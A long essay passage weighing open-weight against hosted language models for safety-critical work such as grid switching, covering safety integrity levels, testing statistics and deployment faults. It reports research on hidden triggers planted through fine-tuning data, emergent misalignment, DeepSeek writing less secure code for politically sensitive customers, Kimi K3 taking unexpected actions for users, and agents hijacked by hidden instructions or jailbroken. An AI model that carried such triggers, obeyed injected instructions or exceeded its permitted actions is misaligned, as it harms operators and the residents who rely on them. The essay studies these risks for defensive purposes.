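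Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, replies that most users don't need to be able to reproduce a model to benefit from auditing and customising it. This seems right for many uses. A utility can write new test questions from its own unpublished records, which the model is unlikely to have seen. Hosted models seldom come with their training data either. But Frank is writing mainly about startups and business software, and the argument is weaker for a control room, where dangerous cases are rare and the operator may not know which ones to test.

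The size of open models can also be a problem. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. Few water companies have that much hardware, and even fewer employ anyone who could trace an error through the model's layers. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that having the weights is "necessary but not sufficient" for a fallback.

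Proponents answer that an operator can use a smaller model, since much of the work does not need the largest one, although one of the Nordic nuclear operators found its small offline model limiting. They add that an operator can rent servers from a cloud company. Renting brings back the network link and dependence on an outside company, but if one host drops the model, another can offer the same weights, which is impossible with a model that only its developer holds. Several utilities, or a government, can also share the hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could build domestic capacity for running models in government and critical infrastructure for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

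Microsoft and its co-signatories respond to the shortage of expertise by pointing out that many outside researchers can examine an open model and report its faults. This is a real advantage over closed models, where outsiders can see only the answers. But those researchers will mostly test the original model on general tasks, while the utility runs a compressed or fine-tuned copy on its own breaker labels, so its engineers still have to do the most relevant tests themselves. BSA asks governments for guidance on checking where an open model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it, which suggests that even software companies find these checks difficult.

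Outside testing doesn't always require public weights. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026, they compared it with closed models whose outer safeguards had been switched off, presumably with the developers' help. Regulators could demand similar access to any hosted model that a power company wants to use. But with public weights, testers don't need anyone's permission, and they can keep testing after the developer loses interest.

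Inspecting a model also doesn't fix its faults. Grogan, one of the strongest advocates of government-held weights, thinks that language models invent facts because of how they work, and that adding parameters will not stop this. If so, a utility with full control of its model will still get some confident wrong answers and need something outside the model to catch them.

### Keeping a version and its faults

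Freezing a model version preserves its flaws. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on users' behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and advises them to set explicit limits on what it may do. An operator who freezes this version for five years keeps that behavior the whole time, while the provider of a hosted model might correct it in the next update.

Engineers can work around a fault they know about. If a utility's tests show that its assistant confuses breakers 14A and 14B, the utility can relabel one of them or require a second signature for both. A provider's automatic update might remove this fault but introduce another that nobody at the utility has found yet. With an open model, the utility can choose when to install a newer version, after testing it alongside the current one. This requires someone responsible for following the developer's warnings, with the budget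 to repeat the tests. A large utility may manage this, but automatic updates could well be safer for a small one without such staff.

The age of a fixed version matters less if it is only a backup. An operator whose data may leave the building could use a hosted model day to day and keep an open one on site. The backup will often be weaker. In the July tests, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. This suggests that a backup could struggle with long tasks that the main model handles well, although hacking is a poor proxy for restoring power. Staff would therefore need to know which tasks to take over when the operator switches to the backup, and to have practised doing them by hand.

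## The case that general-purpose models are not ready for safety-critical work

A utility that holds a model's weights can test the model for as long as it likes, but that helps little if no practical amount of testing could show that the model is safe enough. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, think nobody has shown that today's general-purpose models are safe enough. They hold every supplier and buyer to the same standard of providing evidence that the system is fit for one stated task.

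Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, want developers to defend a "scoped and falsifiable claim", as makers of other defence and safety equipment do. "This model is safe" is too vague to qualify, but a test could disprove a claim such as "On this network, the assistant names the wrong breaker in fewer than 1 in 10,000 switching orders". They find no scoped, falsifiable claims supporting the military use of foundation models, the general-purpose models used in products such as ChatGPT.

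They also say the claim that keeping weights private protects national security is unsubstantiated, partly because attackers can copy training data and parameters from a hosted model by querying it. This overstates what such attacks achieve. One study they cite, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, is about extracting only part of a model, which is much less useful than having all the weights. But their point about accuracy doesn't depend on this argument, because a model that mistranslates intercepted messages will do so for any army that runs it, with or without an export licence.

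Khlaaf and colleagues do favour limiting the flow of personal data, and of models trained on it, because an enemy could misuse both to find targets. Their argument about accidents is as much a problem for supporters of open weights as for supporters of export controls, and some supporters of open weights have adopted it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, repeats the complaint that organisations using these models for surveillance and targeting have yet to show that they developed them rigorously.

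### How engineers decide that a system is safe enough

If the pressure control on a steam boiler fails, the boiler can burst, so its engineers list overpressure as a hazard. Suppose the pressure would run too high once in 10 years, and the regulator's tolerable rate is one burst in 5,000 years. The boiler then needs an automatic shut-off that fails no more than once in every 500 times it is needed. The engineers have to show that their shut-off is this reliable, using test records, design reviews and data on the parts. The resulting document is called a safety case. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes it as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment.

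Safety in this sense is relative to a limit that somebody has chosen. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. He proposed a much lower target for designers. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure the risk and others should decide how much is acceptable. Khlaaf and West criticize AI companies for now both measuring the risk and deciding how much is acceptable.

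Engineers express the performance they need as a safety integrity level, or SIL. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety equipment, has four levels, with one scale for functions needed no more than about once a year and another for functions that work more often or all the time.

| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Often or always working: dangerous failures |
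|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | one in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | one in 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | one in 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | one in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

The boiler's shut-off, at 1 in 500, falls within SIL 2. Traffic lights could need SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls SIL 4, according to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Only dangerous failures count, so the figure excludes times when the shut-off stops the boiler for no reason, which is a nuisance but hurts nobody.

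These numbers apply to random hardware faults, such as a valve that sticks. A software mistake is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. The standard therefore covers software mainly by setting rules for how people develop it, according to the software company itemis, and each higher level requires stricter methods of specifying, building and checking it. Programmers write down what the program must do and then show that the code does it.

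### Why a general-purpose model does not fit the method

A boiler's pressure shut-off takes one action based on one reading, so engineers can list nearly everything that might go wrong. With an AI assistant, a dispatcher can type anything, and the software may add maintenance records, weather warnings and unfinished notes from the last shift. Nobody can list all the possible combinations, and a small change in wording sometimes changes the answer.

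The model also has no specification to check it against. The National Academies point out that a set of training examples takes the specification's place, and the operator of an open model seldom has the full set. Reviewers cannot compare the weights with a written requirement, which is the usual way to check safety software, so the utility has to depend heavily on test results.

Khlaaf and West consider general benchmarks a poor replacement for testing a system against the requirements of its specific use. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf and West also object when AI companies use the term "safety case" for an argument that a model won't undermine its overseers or cause a catastrophe. Those concerns are reasonable, but a utility can't use evidence about them to estimate how often its assistant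 will confuse two breakers.

Engineers often make up for an unreliable part by installing several. This works as long as the parts don't all fail together, but copies of one model tend to do so. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic signals in San Francisco, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) reports that the company's remote operators appear to have been overwhelmed. Language models are a different kind of system from Waymo's cars, but copies of a language model share faults in the same way.

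Combining different models helps less when they fail on the same cases. If three models vote, each is wrong 1 time in 100, and their errors are unrelated, two or more will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000. If a fifth of each model's errors fall on cases that all three get wrong, the vote fails at least 1 time in 500, about seven times as often. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examined this problem for conventional programs written by separate teams, and concluded that no experiment could justify assuming independent failures at the reliability life-critical systems need.

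Carchidi adds that a safety-critical system should give the same output every time it gets the same input. Open models do fairly well on this because an operator can freeze the version and set the software to pick the most probable word each time. The model will then make the same mistake on every run, which at least makes the mistake easier to find.

Giving the model a narrower task removes much of the difficulty. A utility could restrict it to choosing one of 40 approved switching sequences, using a form with fixed fields. Engineers could then list the hazards and write a specification for the whole arrangement. The National Academies similarly recommend building a system that is safer than the learned component inside it. They compare an image classifier that is 97 percent accurate with an error rate of one in a billion, which they give as a common baseline for a whole safety-critical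 system. The comparison is a little unfair, because a car's camera takes another image a fraction of a second later. Still, the classifier's error rate is 30 million times too high, and other sensors or a runtime monitor would have to reduce the system's error rate to the baseline.

### What failure-free testing can prove

Testing can put an upper limit on a model's error rate even when nobody understands how the model works. If the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Engineers who want 95 percent confidence set this chance equal to 0.05, which gives an upper limit of p ≈ 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 3,000 switching tasks without a failure, the lowest limit a utility could claim at that confidence level is about 1 in 1,000.

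The same rule applies to hours of operation. SIL 2 requires a function in continuous use to have fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. To show this, engineers need about 3 million hours without a failure, which would take one unit about 340 years. If the unit fails once, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 540 years. Each higher level takes ten times as long as the one below it.

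Butler and Finelli found that ordinary life-critical software would also need an exorbitant amount of testing. They concluded that engineers could not get around this by tracking how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise found that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". But language models lack the specification and design record that engineers can also use to assess conventional software.

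Testing many units in parallel saves time, since a thousand of them accumulate 3 million hours in 125 days. This works for valves, which stick at different times, but identical copies of a language model add evidence only if they face different situations. A test that runs from April to early August can't show how the model handles ice storms, no matter how many copies are running.

With simulation, testers don't have to wait for the next ice storm. A dispatcher who consults an assistant 20 times a day would make 2.5 million requests in 3 million hours, which a large set of servers could process fairly quickly. Checking the answers is the hard part, because at five minutes each it would take one engineer more than 120 working years. A program that calculates how current flows through the network could check switching orders automatically, but its results would be only as good as its model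 of the network, which might not show that a repair crew had gone to the wrong line. A utility with a checker that good should also use it to check the assistant's orders before they reach the breakers.

Similar test cases also weaken the result. Engineers might produce 3,000 tasks by inventing 100 situations and writing each one 30 ways. If the model tends to get all the versions of a situation right or all of them wrong, they have only about 100 independent trials, and the limit they can claim is 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

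Reliability is much easier to show by testing for functions that people rarely need. About 30,000 representative trials without a failure would show a failure chance below 1 in 10,000, which meets the SIL 4 figure for such functions, though a certifier would still want the specification and the design evidence. The statistics therefore leave room for language models in some safety roles, but they mostly rule out proof by testing for systems that work all day. An assistant in a busy control room is much closer to that kind of system. At 20 requests a day, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means a wrong answer every 50 days on average.

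### Advice and the person who checks it

Supporters can reply that a person makes the decision, since most confirmed uses involve documents or advice. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, says the same about targeting. In a clip in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, he says humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Khlaaf, who worked on nuclear, defence and aviation safety before joining OpenAI and later AI Now, answered on the programme that people tend to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it, which researchers call automation bias.

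How much a human reviewer helps depends on how many errors they catch. If the model is wrong 1 time in 100, a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten reduces the error rate to 1 in 1,000, while one who catches half reduces it to 1 in 200. A safety engineer would treat the reviewer as one more safeguard and ask for evidence of how many errors they catch. Cooper also praised AI tools for doing in seconds what used to take hours or days, but some of that time was presumably spent on checking.

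Khlaaf gave the example of a language model that Israeli forces used to translate intercepted Arabic. The model mistranslated a word for a payment as "payload", and people ended up on a target list, though somebody caught the mistake. Khlaaf is more concerned that several AI systems feed into one another before anyone approves a strike. If each of four steps is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all four will be right only about 81 percent of the time.

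In a separate statement, Khlaaf argues that if models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable to advise the people who choose targets. This goes too far as a general rule, because a person with an independent source and the time to consult it does remove errors. Limiting a model to advice is a good safeguard when an engineer searches plant documents, since the engineer can open the page the system cites. It is a poor safeguard in targeting, because an officer approving targets under fire may have nothing to check a recommendation against except the system that made it.

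Khlaaf's own accuracy figures deserve some caution. The statement gives accuracy as "often" 50 percent, and Khlaaf said 30 to 60 percent in the interview. Neither figure is for a stated task, so neither can be tested by the standard of *Mind the Gap*.

### Comparing models with people

Human dispatchers confuse breakers too. Khlaaf and West still reject average human performance as the limit for acceptable risk, partly because engineers developed their methods for systems that human labour could not replace. That reason doesn't apply to switching orders, which people write now. If a model made half as many mistakes as a dispatcher on the same orders, it would be odd to reject it for failing a standard that the dispatcher also fails.

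Their other, better reason is that AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do, so the same average failure rate can carry very different risks. For example, 100 control rooms might face the same unfamiliar fault during an ice storm. If each dispatcher independently has a 1 percent chance of mishandling it, about one room will make the mistake in each storm. If all the rooms rely on a model that misreads one storm in 100, they will all make the mistake together in that storm and none will in the others. The average is the same, but a grid can usually cope with losing one district at a time. This is why risk analysts assess the chance of a single event killing many people separately from each person's yearly chance of dying.

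Comparing a model with people is therefore fair for work that people do today, as long as someone counts both sets of errors on the same cases and limits how many control rooms depend on one model. The comparison doesn't justify replacing an automatic shut-off with a model, because the relay it would replace already meets its safety integrity level (SIL).

### Progress and the cost of waiting

Some of the evidence against the models is getting old. The National Academies described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024 and focused on physical systems, with little attention to chatbots. Khlaaf has said since 2024 that models of this kind can't solve tasks outside their training data, which is hard to reconcile with what they do now. Democracy Now! cited a Financial Times report about a cyberattack on a Taiwanese government target in which the AI kept re-ranking its plans as evidence came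 in. But an attacker needs only one success in many attempts, while a protective system has to work nearly every time. Carchidi sees the same gap in the test results, where benchmark scores are rising without any guarantee of performance.

Progress doesn't shorten the test, either. Even a model that never made a dangerous error would need 3 million error-free hours to prove it, and the count restarts with each new version. Few operators will want to keep an old model long enough to finish. Better models help most where the tolerable error rate is high enough to test. A model that fails 1 time in 50 can't meet a utility's requirement of fewer than 1 error in 1,000, but a model that fails 1 time in 20,000 will probably pass a test of 3,000 representative tasks.

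In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) proposes banning generative AI from weapon control until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations, the false statements it produces with apparent confidence. Cummings notes, in Carchidi's summary, that the armed forces spent 30 years developing drones, whereas generative AI went into use without such a period of development. Carchidi would rather fund a replacement and asks the US government to invest $1.5 billion over five years in systems that combine machine learning with explicit rules.

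Refusing to use the models can also harm people. If an assistant would restore power two hours sooner, refusing it leaves people who depend on medical equipment at home without power for those two hours. The National Academies accept that a society can set its tolerable risk too low and hold back useful inventions, and they note that the Wright brothers took risks in flight that people would not accept today. But the Wrights were risking their own lives, while a utility's software can endanger residents who had no say in choosing it.

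US defence secretary Pete Hegseth says that America will win the AI race by becoming an "AI-first warfighting force". Khlaaf and West reply that fear of losing a race is a poor way to decide how many deaths are acceptable, and that unreliable systems could leave the United States weaker. A regulator should consider what is lost by going without a model, but should do so when setting the tolerable failure rate, before anyone sees the test results. For document search, a model is easy to justify because a wrong answer seldom does harm before someone notices, and going without the model wastes hours of staff time. For switching orders, restoring power faster could justify accepting a few more errors if the dispatcher has time to check each step and separate equipment blocks dangerous ones. Only an enormous benefit could justify putting a general-purpose model in charge of a reactor's shutdown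 or a missile warning, and nobody has identified one.

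## How open models can fail in ways that hosted models do not

Open and hosted models share the basic faults that make them hard to trust with safety-critical work, so a utility gets these faults whether it downloads the weights or pays for access over a network. Both kinds of model invent facts, such as a maintenance order that does not exist, because they produce likely text whether or not any record supports it. They do worse on inputs unlike their training data, such as data from a relay that only one region uses. They also misread instructions, especially when a request has two reasonable meanings.

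Openness can add faults, but comparisons of open and hosted models often confuse its effects with those of other causes. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and most are less capable than the best hosted ones. An open model may therefore do badly because of how its developer trained it or because it is weaker. If the same weights work properly on their developer's own servers, openness is the likely cause. If other developers' open models don't have the fault, the developer's training is a better explanation. If weak hosted models also have the fault, the cause is probably low capability.

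### What fine-tuning changes besides the task

Suppose a utility fine-tunes an open model on 5,000 old switching orders. For each order, the training software measures the probability the model assigned to the correct text and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. But the model uses the same weights for everything else, including reading weather warnings and questioning unsafe requests. Even if the utility trains only a few small added matrices, the model uses them in every later calculation, and nothing confines their effect to switching orders. The old orders are also all complete, so the model might learn to produce a complete order even when a record is missing.

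The most worrying side effect is emergent misalignment, in which training a model in a narrow bad habit leads to bad behaviour in general. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless version of the effect, also from Betley's group. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned to use 208 obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, it took on a 19th-century persona on other subjects as well.

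Sometimes nobody could spot the side effect by reading the training data. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on 100,000 lists of numbers, which a copy of the same model had written after being told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but in one run the fine-tuned model answered 74 percent of everyday questions in German when the questions included a name from the training prompts. Earlier research found that this transfer works only if both models start from the same weights, as they do when engineers train one copy of a model on another copy's output.

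Training meant to prevent bad behaviour can also hide it. Some developers add an instruction to the training prompts that openly asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to behave well when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026 that such a model can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the instruction. A utility that tests the model only with ordinary prompts would miss this misbehaviour.

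Hosted models can fail this way too. GPT-4.1 is a hosted model that customers can fine-tune through OpenAI, and the bird names affected it much more than they affected open models. The main difference is that an open model can be fine-tuned without a provider's checks. NTIA's *Public Safety*, another chapter of its 2024 report, notes that a provider can screen the data customers send and mix in examples of safe behaviour during fine-tuning. A utility working from downloaded weights can do the same, but nobody requires it to, and the contractor who sold it the model may have already fine-tuned it without saying so. The utility therefore needs to test the fine-tuned model on work it was not trained for, even if fine-tuning has improved its scores on switching orders.

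### The same weights on different servers

A weights file needs other software to produce answers. A template turns the conversation into a single text, with markers that show where each speaker begins. A server runs the model's calculations and picks words according to its settings. Another program searches the output for tool calls, which are structured requests such as one to read the position of breaker 14A. The provider of a hosted model chooses all these parts and tests them together, while users of an open model often assemble them from several sources.

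An open model can fail badly on one server even when the same weights work well on another. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's experience running Moonshot's Kimi K2 model on vLLM, a popular open-source server program. On a standard set of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 tool calls, all valid. The same weights on vLLM produced only 218 valid ones.

The engineer traced the failures to three faults in how the template and the server program worked together. vLLM had left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool. The template also garbled any earlier message that had no text in it. vLLM also discarded valid calls whose labels were in a slightly unusual format. Fixes to the template raised the number of working calls to about 1,000.

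The missing marker is the most alarming of these failures for a control room because it raised no error, and the server recorded most of the affected requests as normally completed. An assistant that should have looked up the breaker's position would have written a plausible answer instead.

About 300 calls still failed after the fixes, many because the model mistakenly tried to call tools that were not provided in the request. This mistake does no harm on Moonshot's service, where a component called the Enforcer prevents the model from naming a tool that is not on the list, but vLLM had no equivalent. Someone who tested the hosted version and then ran the weights locally in vLLM would have lost this safeguard, perhaps without knowing it existed.

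Moonshot has tested other companies that run its models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sent the same 4,000 requests to each of them in November 2025. These are some of its results for the September version of Kimi K2:

| Service or software | Tool calls attempted | Validly formed |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 96.7% |
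| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% |

The last column shows only whether a call had the right format, so a correctly formatted request to read the wrong breaker would pass. Nebius's copy attempted about half as many calls as Moonshot's, so it often answered when it should have used a tool. Groq, another host, formatted every call correctly but also differed too often from Moonshot on when to make one. A company's results with one model also don't reliably predict its results with the next. On the related K2 Thinking model, DeepInfra fell from 100 to 87 percent, while Together rose from 72 to 85.

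Moonshot has an interest in these results because it sells a competing service, and its test of when to call a tool treats its own service's choices as correct. Still, the engineer who tried Kimi K2 on vLLM ran into the same problem, and the hosts have had a year to fix their setups. In April 2026, Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* still described differences between its own service and others as "widespread". This is the clearest case of a fault that comes from openness, since the weights were the same throughout.

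Quantisation is one possible cause of such differences. At 16 bits a parameter can take 65,536 values, and at 4 bits only 16, so the software rounds each parameter to the nearest available value. The rounding slightly shifts the probability of every word. This seldom matters when one answer is much more probable than the others, but if the model gives breakers 14A and 14B nearly equal probabilities, it can change which one ranks higher. Later words build on earlier ones, so a long answer has more chances to go wrong. Moonshot includes a long mathematics test in its checks because short tests can miss this damage, but its published scores don't separate the effects of quantisation from those of other causes.

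Mild quantisation may do little harm. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing body, used an 8-bit version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and reproduced the developer's scores on two exam-style tests (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The developer seems to serve the 8-bit version to its own customers too, so hosted models are also quantised, and customers may not know. Moonshot trained its newer Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward. The risk is greatest when a user compresses a model further than its developer tested, perhaps to fit it on a plant's existing server.

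Wrong settings can also make an open model perform badly. Moonshot found that wrong settings for picking words caused a large share of the odd test scores its users had reported. Its own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when its Kimi model reasons before answering. Temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable word, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. A safety engineer would prefer zero because it makes the output repeatable, but the utility would then be running the model against its developer's advice. It could instead keep the recommended temperature and fix the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. Either way, the utility has to test the model with the settings it will use.

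According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model's output can become "highly unstable" if the surrounding software fails to return all of its earlier reasoning, or if K3 takes over a session that another model began. A control room that keeps K3 as a backup would want to hand it the session if the hosted assistant failed halfway through a switching sequence. The control room should instead start a new session and have a dispatcher confirm which breakers are already open. The sensitivity comes from Moonshot's training, but an operator who runs K3 on a local server has to make sure that the software handles it.

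### A fix that reaches only some copies

Correcting an open model online does not correct the copies people have already downloaded. Once Moonshot knew that the template had broken Kimi K2's tool calls, it quickly put a corrected file on Hugging Face, the website where most people download open models. Anyone who had downloaded the model earlier still had the faulty file. vLLM's account lists the corrected versions, but this helps only the users who read it. Operators who had copied the model to an isolated server at a plant in September would have had no reason to check for a correction.

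Each user has to hear about the fault, recognise that their version has it, download the new version and repeat their tests. Moonshot has no list of who has copies of its models, so it cannot recall a faulty one as a carmaker can by using its sales records. NTIA also noted in 2024 that the changes people make to their own copies are hard to monitor unless those changes are published.

Developers of open models also have trouble learning about faults from users. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) points out that developers can't monitor a model once users run it themselves. De Gregorio is mainly concerned with criminals, who want to avoid monitoring, but developers are equally unable to see the errors that occur at an honest utility. If six utilities each see their assistant confuse a closed breaker with an open one, each may assume the problem is specific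 to its own system. A hosted provider with permission to read their logs could notice the pattern, though utilities with classified documents would probably refuse that permission.

Renaming a model makes its faults even harder to trace. A company can fine-tune an open model, compress it and sell it as its own maintenance assistant. As Willison (2026) explains, Kimi K2's licence requires a product to display the model's name only if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Few suppliers of software for water companies are that large. When someone discovers a fault in Kimi K2, these suppliers' customers may not realise that it affects them. Kimi K3's licence requires big companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, so Moonshot can at least contact its largest hosts.

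A utility can check a model file's origin with a checksum, a short code that a program calculates from the whole file. If the code matches the developer's, the file is an exact copy. But fine-tuning or quantising the model changes the checksum completely, so the utility has to trust the supplier's account of where the model came from.

Developers can't recall a faulty open model, which is a disadvantage of openness however good the developer or the model. But an outside engineer was able to find the Kimi K2 faults by examining the template, the server program and the raw output, which customers of a hosted service usually can't do. Faults in open models may well be diagnosed sooner as a result, though the fixes reach fewer of the people who need them.

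### Triggers that ordinary tests miss

A model can pass its tests and still fail when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on examples of cheating at minor tasks. Training on these examples alone had almost no effect on the model's other behavior. When the researchers added clean examples to the training data, the share of harmful answers rose from 6.7 to 15.7 percent on prompts that contained the trigger. It did not rise on ordinary prompts, so tests without the trigger would have missed the increase. In a harmless version of the experiment, the share of answers in a 19th-century persona rose from 8.1 to 71.9 percent when the prompt contained a particular name.

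An auditor who tested the suspicious examples by themselves would have found little wrong with them, because the hidden trigger would have taken effect only after a utility combined them with its own clean data. People had expected clean data to dilute a trigger or leave it unchanged. The experiments used small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how often this happens in larger ones, but small models are what many plants can afford to run and fine-tune.

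Testing the finished model can also miss a trigger. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that appears in one request out of 100,000. A random sample of 3,000 test tasks has only about a 3 percent chance of including it. One control room making 20 requests a day would use the phrase about once in 14 years, but if 100 control rooms used the model, one of them would use it about every 50 days.

Testers are much better at finding a hidden trigger if they can guess what it might be. Clarke and colleagues found that a phrase similar to the trigger produced part of the effect, so an approximate guess can be enough to raise suspicion. Testers who have the weights can also try as many guesses as they like and look for unusual activity inside the model. But no one can yet certify by inspection that a large model has no trigger. Someone could poison the training data of a hosted model too, but with an open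 model, more people can alter the file before it reaches the control room, including whoever fine-tuned, compressed or re-uploaded it.

A model can also react badly to particular words even if nobody planned it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the best-known case. The security company gave DeepSeek's R1 model 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase describing the customer. For the same tasks, 19 percent of the programs had security flaws when no customer was named, and 27.2 percent did when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet.

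That is an increase of 43 percent, but the sample was fairly small. CrowdStrike ran each task five times, producing 250 programs for each phrase, so about 68 were flawed instead of 48. Another language model scored the programs, and it agreed with a human about which code was vulnerable 91 percent of the time. CrowdStrike also tried 121 combinations of phrases, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about six would look significant by chance. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the increase came from mentioning Tibet and how much from mentioning industrial control.

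The overall pattern is more convincing than any one figure. The phrases that made R1's code less secure mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government. In a follow-up, R1 repeatedly left severe security holes in a website for a Uyghur group. In one version, anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. R1's website for a football fan club had much milder flaws. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. Western models almost always wrote the code.

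CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which training the model to follow the Chinese government's positions also taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and this association affected its code. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. The problem is much more likely to come from the developer than from openness, since CrowdStrike compared DeepSeek's model with two Western open models. Openness helped the investigation, because CrowdStrike could run the raw weights and rule out a filter on DeepSeek's own service as the cause of the refusals.

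The fault can spread to models built from another company's model. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It had the same bias, often more strongly. A utility that bans DeepSeek but allows Llama could still install a model with this fault if a supplier had renamed it.

Hosted products write insecure code too. In tests by OX Security, the app builders Lovable, Base44 and Bolt all produced a simple website with a security hole, even when the request included the word "secure" (The Hacker News, 2025). CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it. For a utility, this means including its own name, region and type of equipment in the test prompts, details an engineer would normally leave out as irrelevant.

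### Comparing open and hosted models directly

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three Chinese open models from DeepSeek with leading American models. It tested them as agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on the American models. In simulated tests, the hijacked agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and gave away passwords. When CAISI used a common trick to get around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

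Compliance with malicious requests is a misuse problem. Hijacking is an attack that threatens honest operators, because an assistant that reads contractors' emails could follow an attacker's instruction instead of a dispatcher's. The differences CAISI found are too large for politics to explain away, although CAISI was not entirely neutral. The Trump administration had told it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

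They also don't show that open models are inherently easy to hijack. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, is also open, and none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it in CAISI's tests. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open models, though not as long as the American hosted ones. That part of the test covered only one malicious task, so it is weak evidence for an exact ranking. Still, the improvement over DeepSeek's 2025 models suggests that robustness depends heavily on the developer.

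Part of the remaining gap comes from how people deploy open models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, while the hosted models in the security tests kept the extra safeguards that their providers give the public. This comparison is fair for a utility choosing between the two as supplied, but it exaggerates the difference between the models themselves, because the utility could add its own filters.

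CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on a robust model often worked on weaker ones too. Open models give attackers one extra advantage, because someone who knows which model a utility uses can practise on an identical copy for months, while a hosted provider might notice thousands of failed attempts and close the account.

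A simpler explanation for ordinary mistakes is that open models are less capable. GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model at its release, and it scored 91.4 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9. On a much longer task, rewriting a program in another programming language, it passed 41.7 percent of the hidden checks, while Opus 4.8 passed 60.7 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 78.0. A utility that chose its model by exam scores could therefore underestimate how often the open one would fail at a job with many steps.

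This gap appears even between models from the same American company, so the developer's nationality doesn't explain it. In tests that CAISI published in December 2025, OpenAI's hosted GPT-5 solved 63.0 percent of a set of real software problems, while OpenAI's own open model, gpt-oss, solved 42.6 percent. Moonshot's open Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56.2 percent. Like most American developers, OpenAI had not released the weights of its strongest model, and an operator who wants open weights can use only what developers choose to publish. In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI put the best Chinese models roughly eight months behind the best American ones. That delay is short compared with the five years a plant might keep using a version it has tested.

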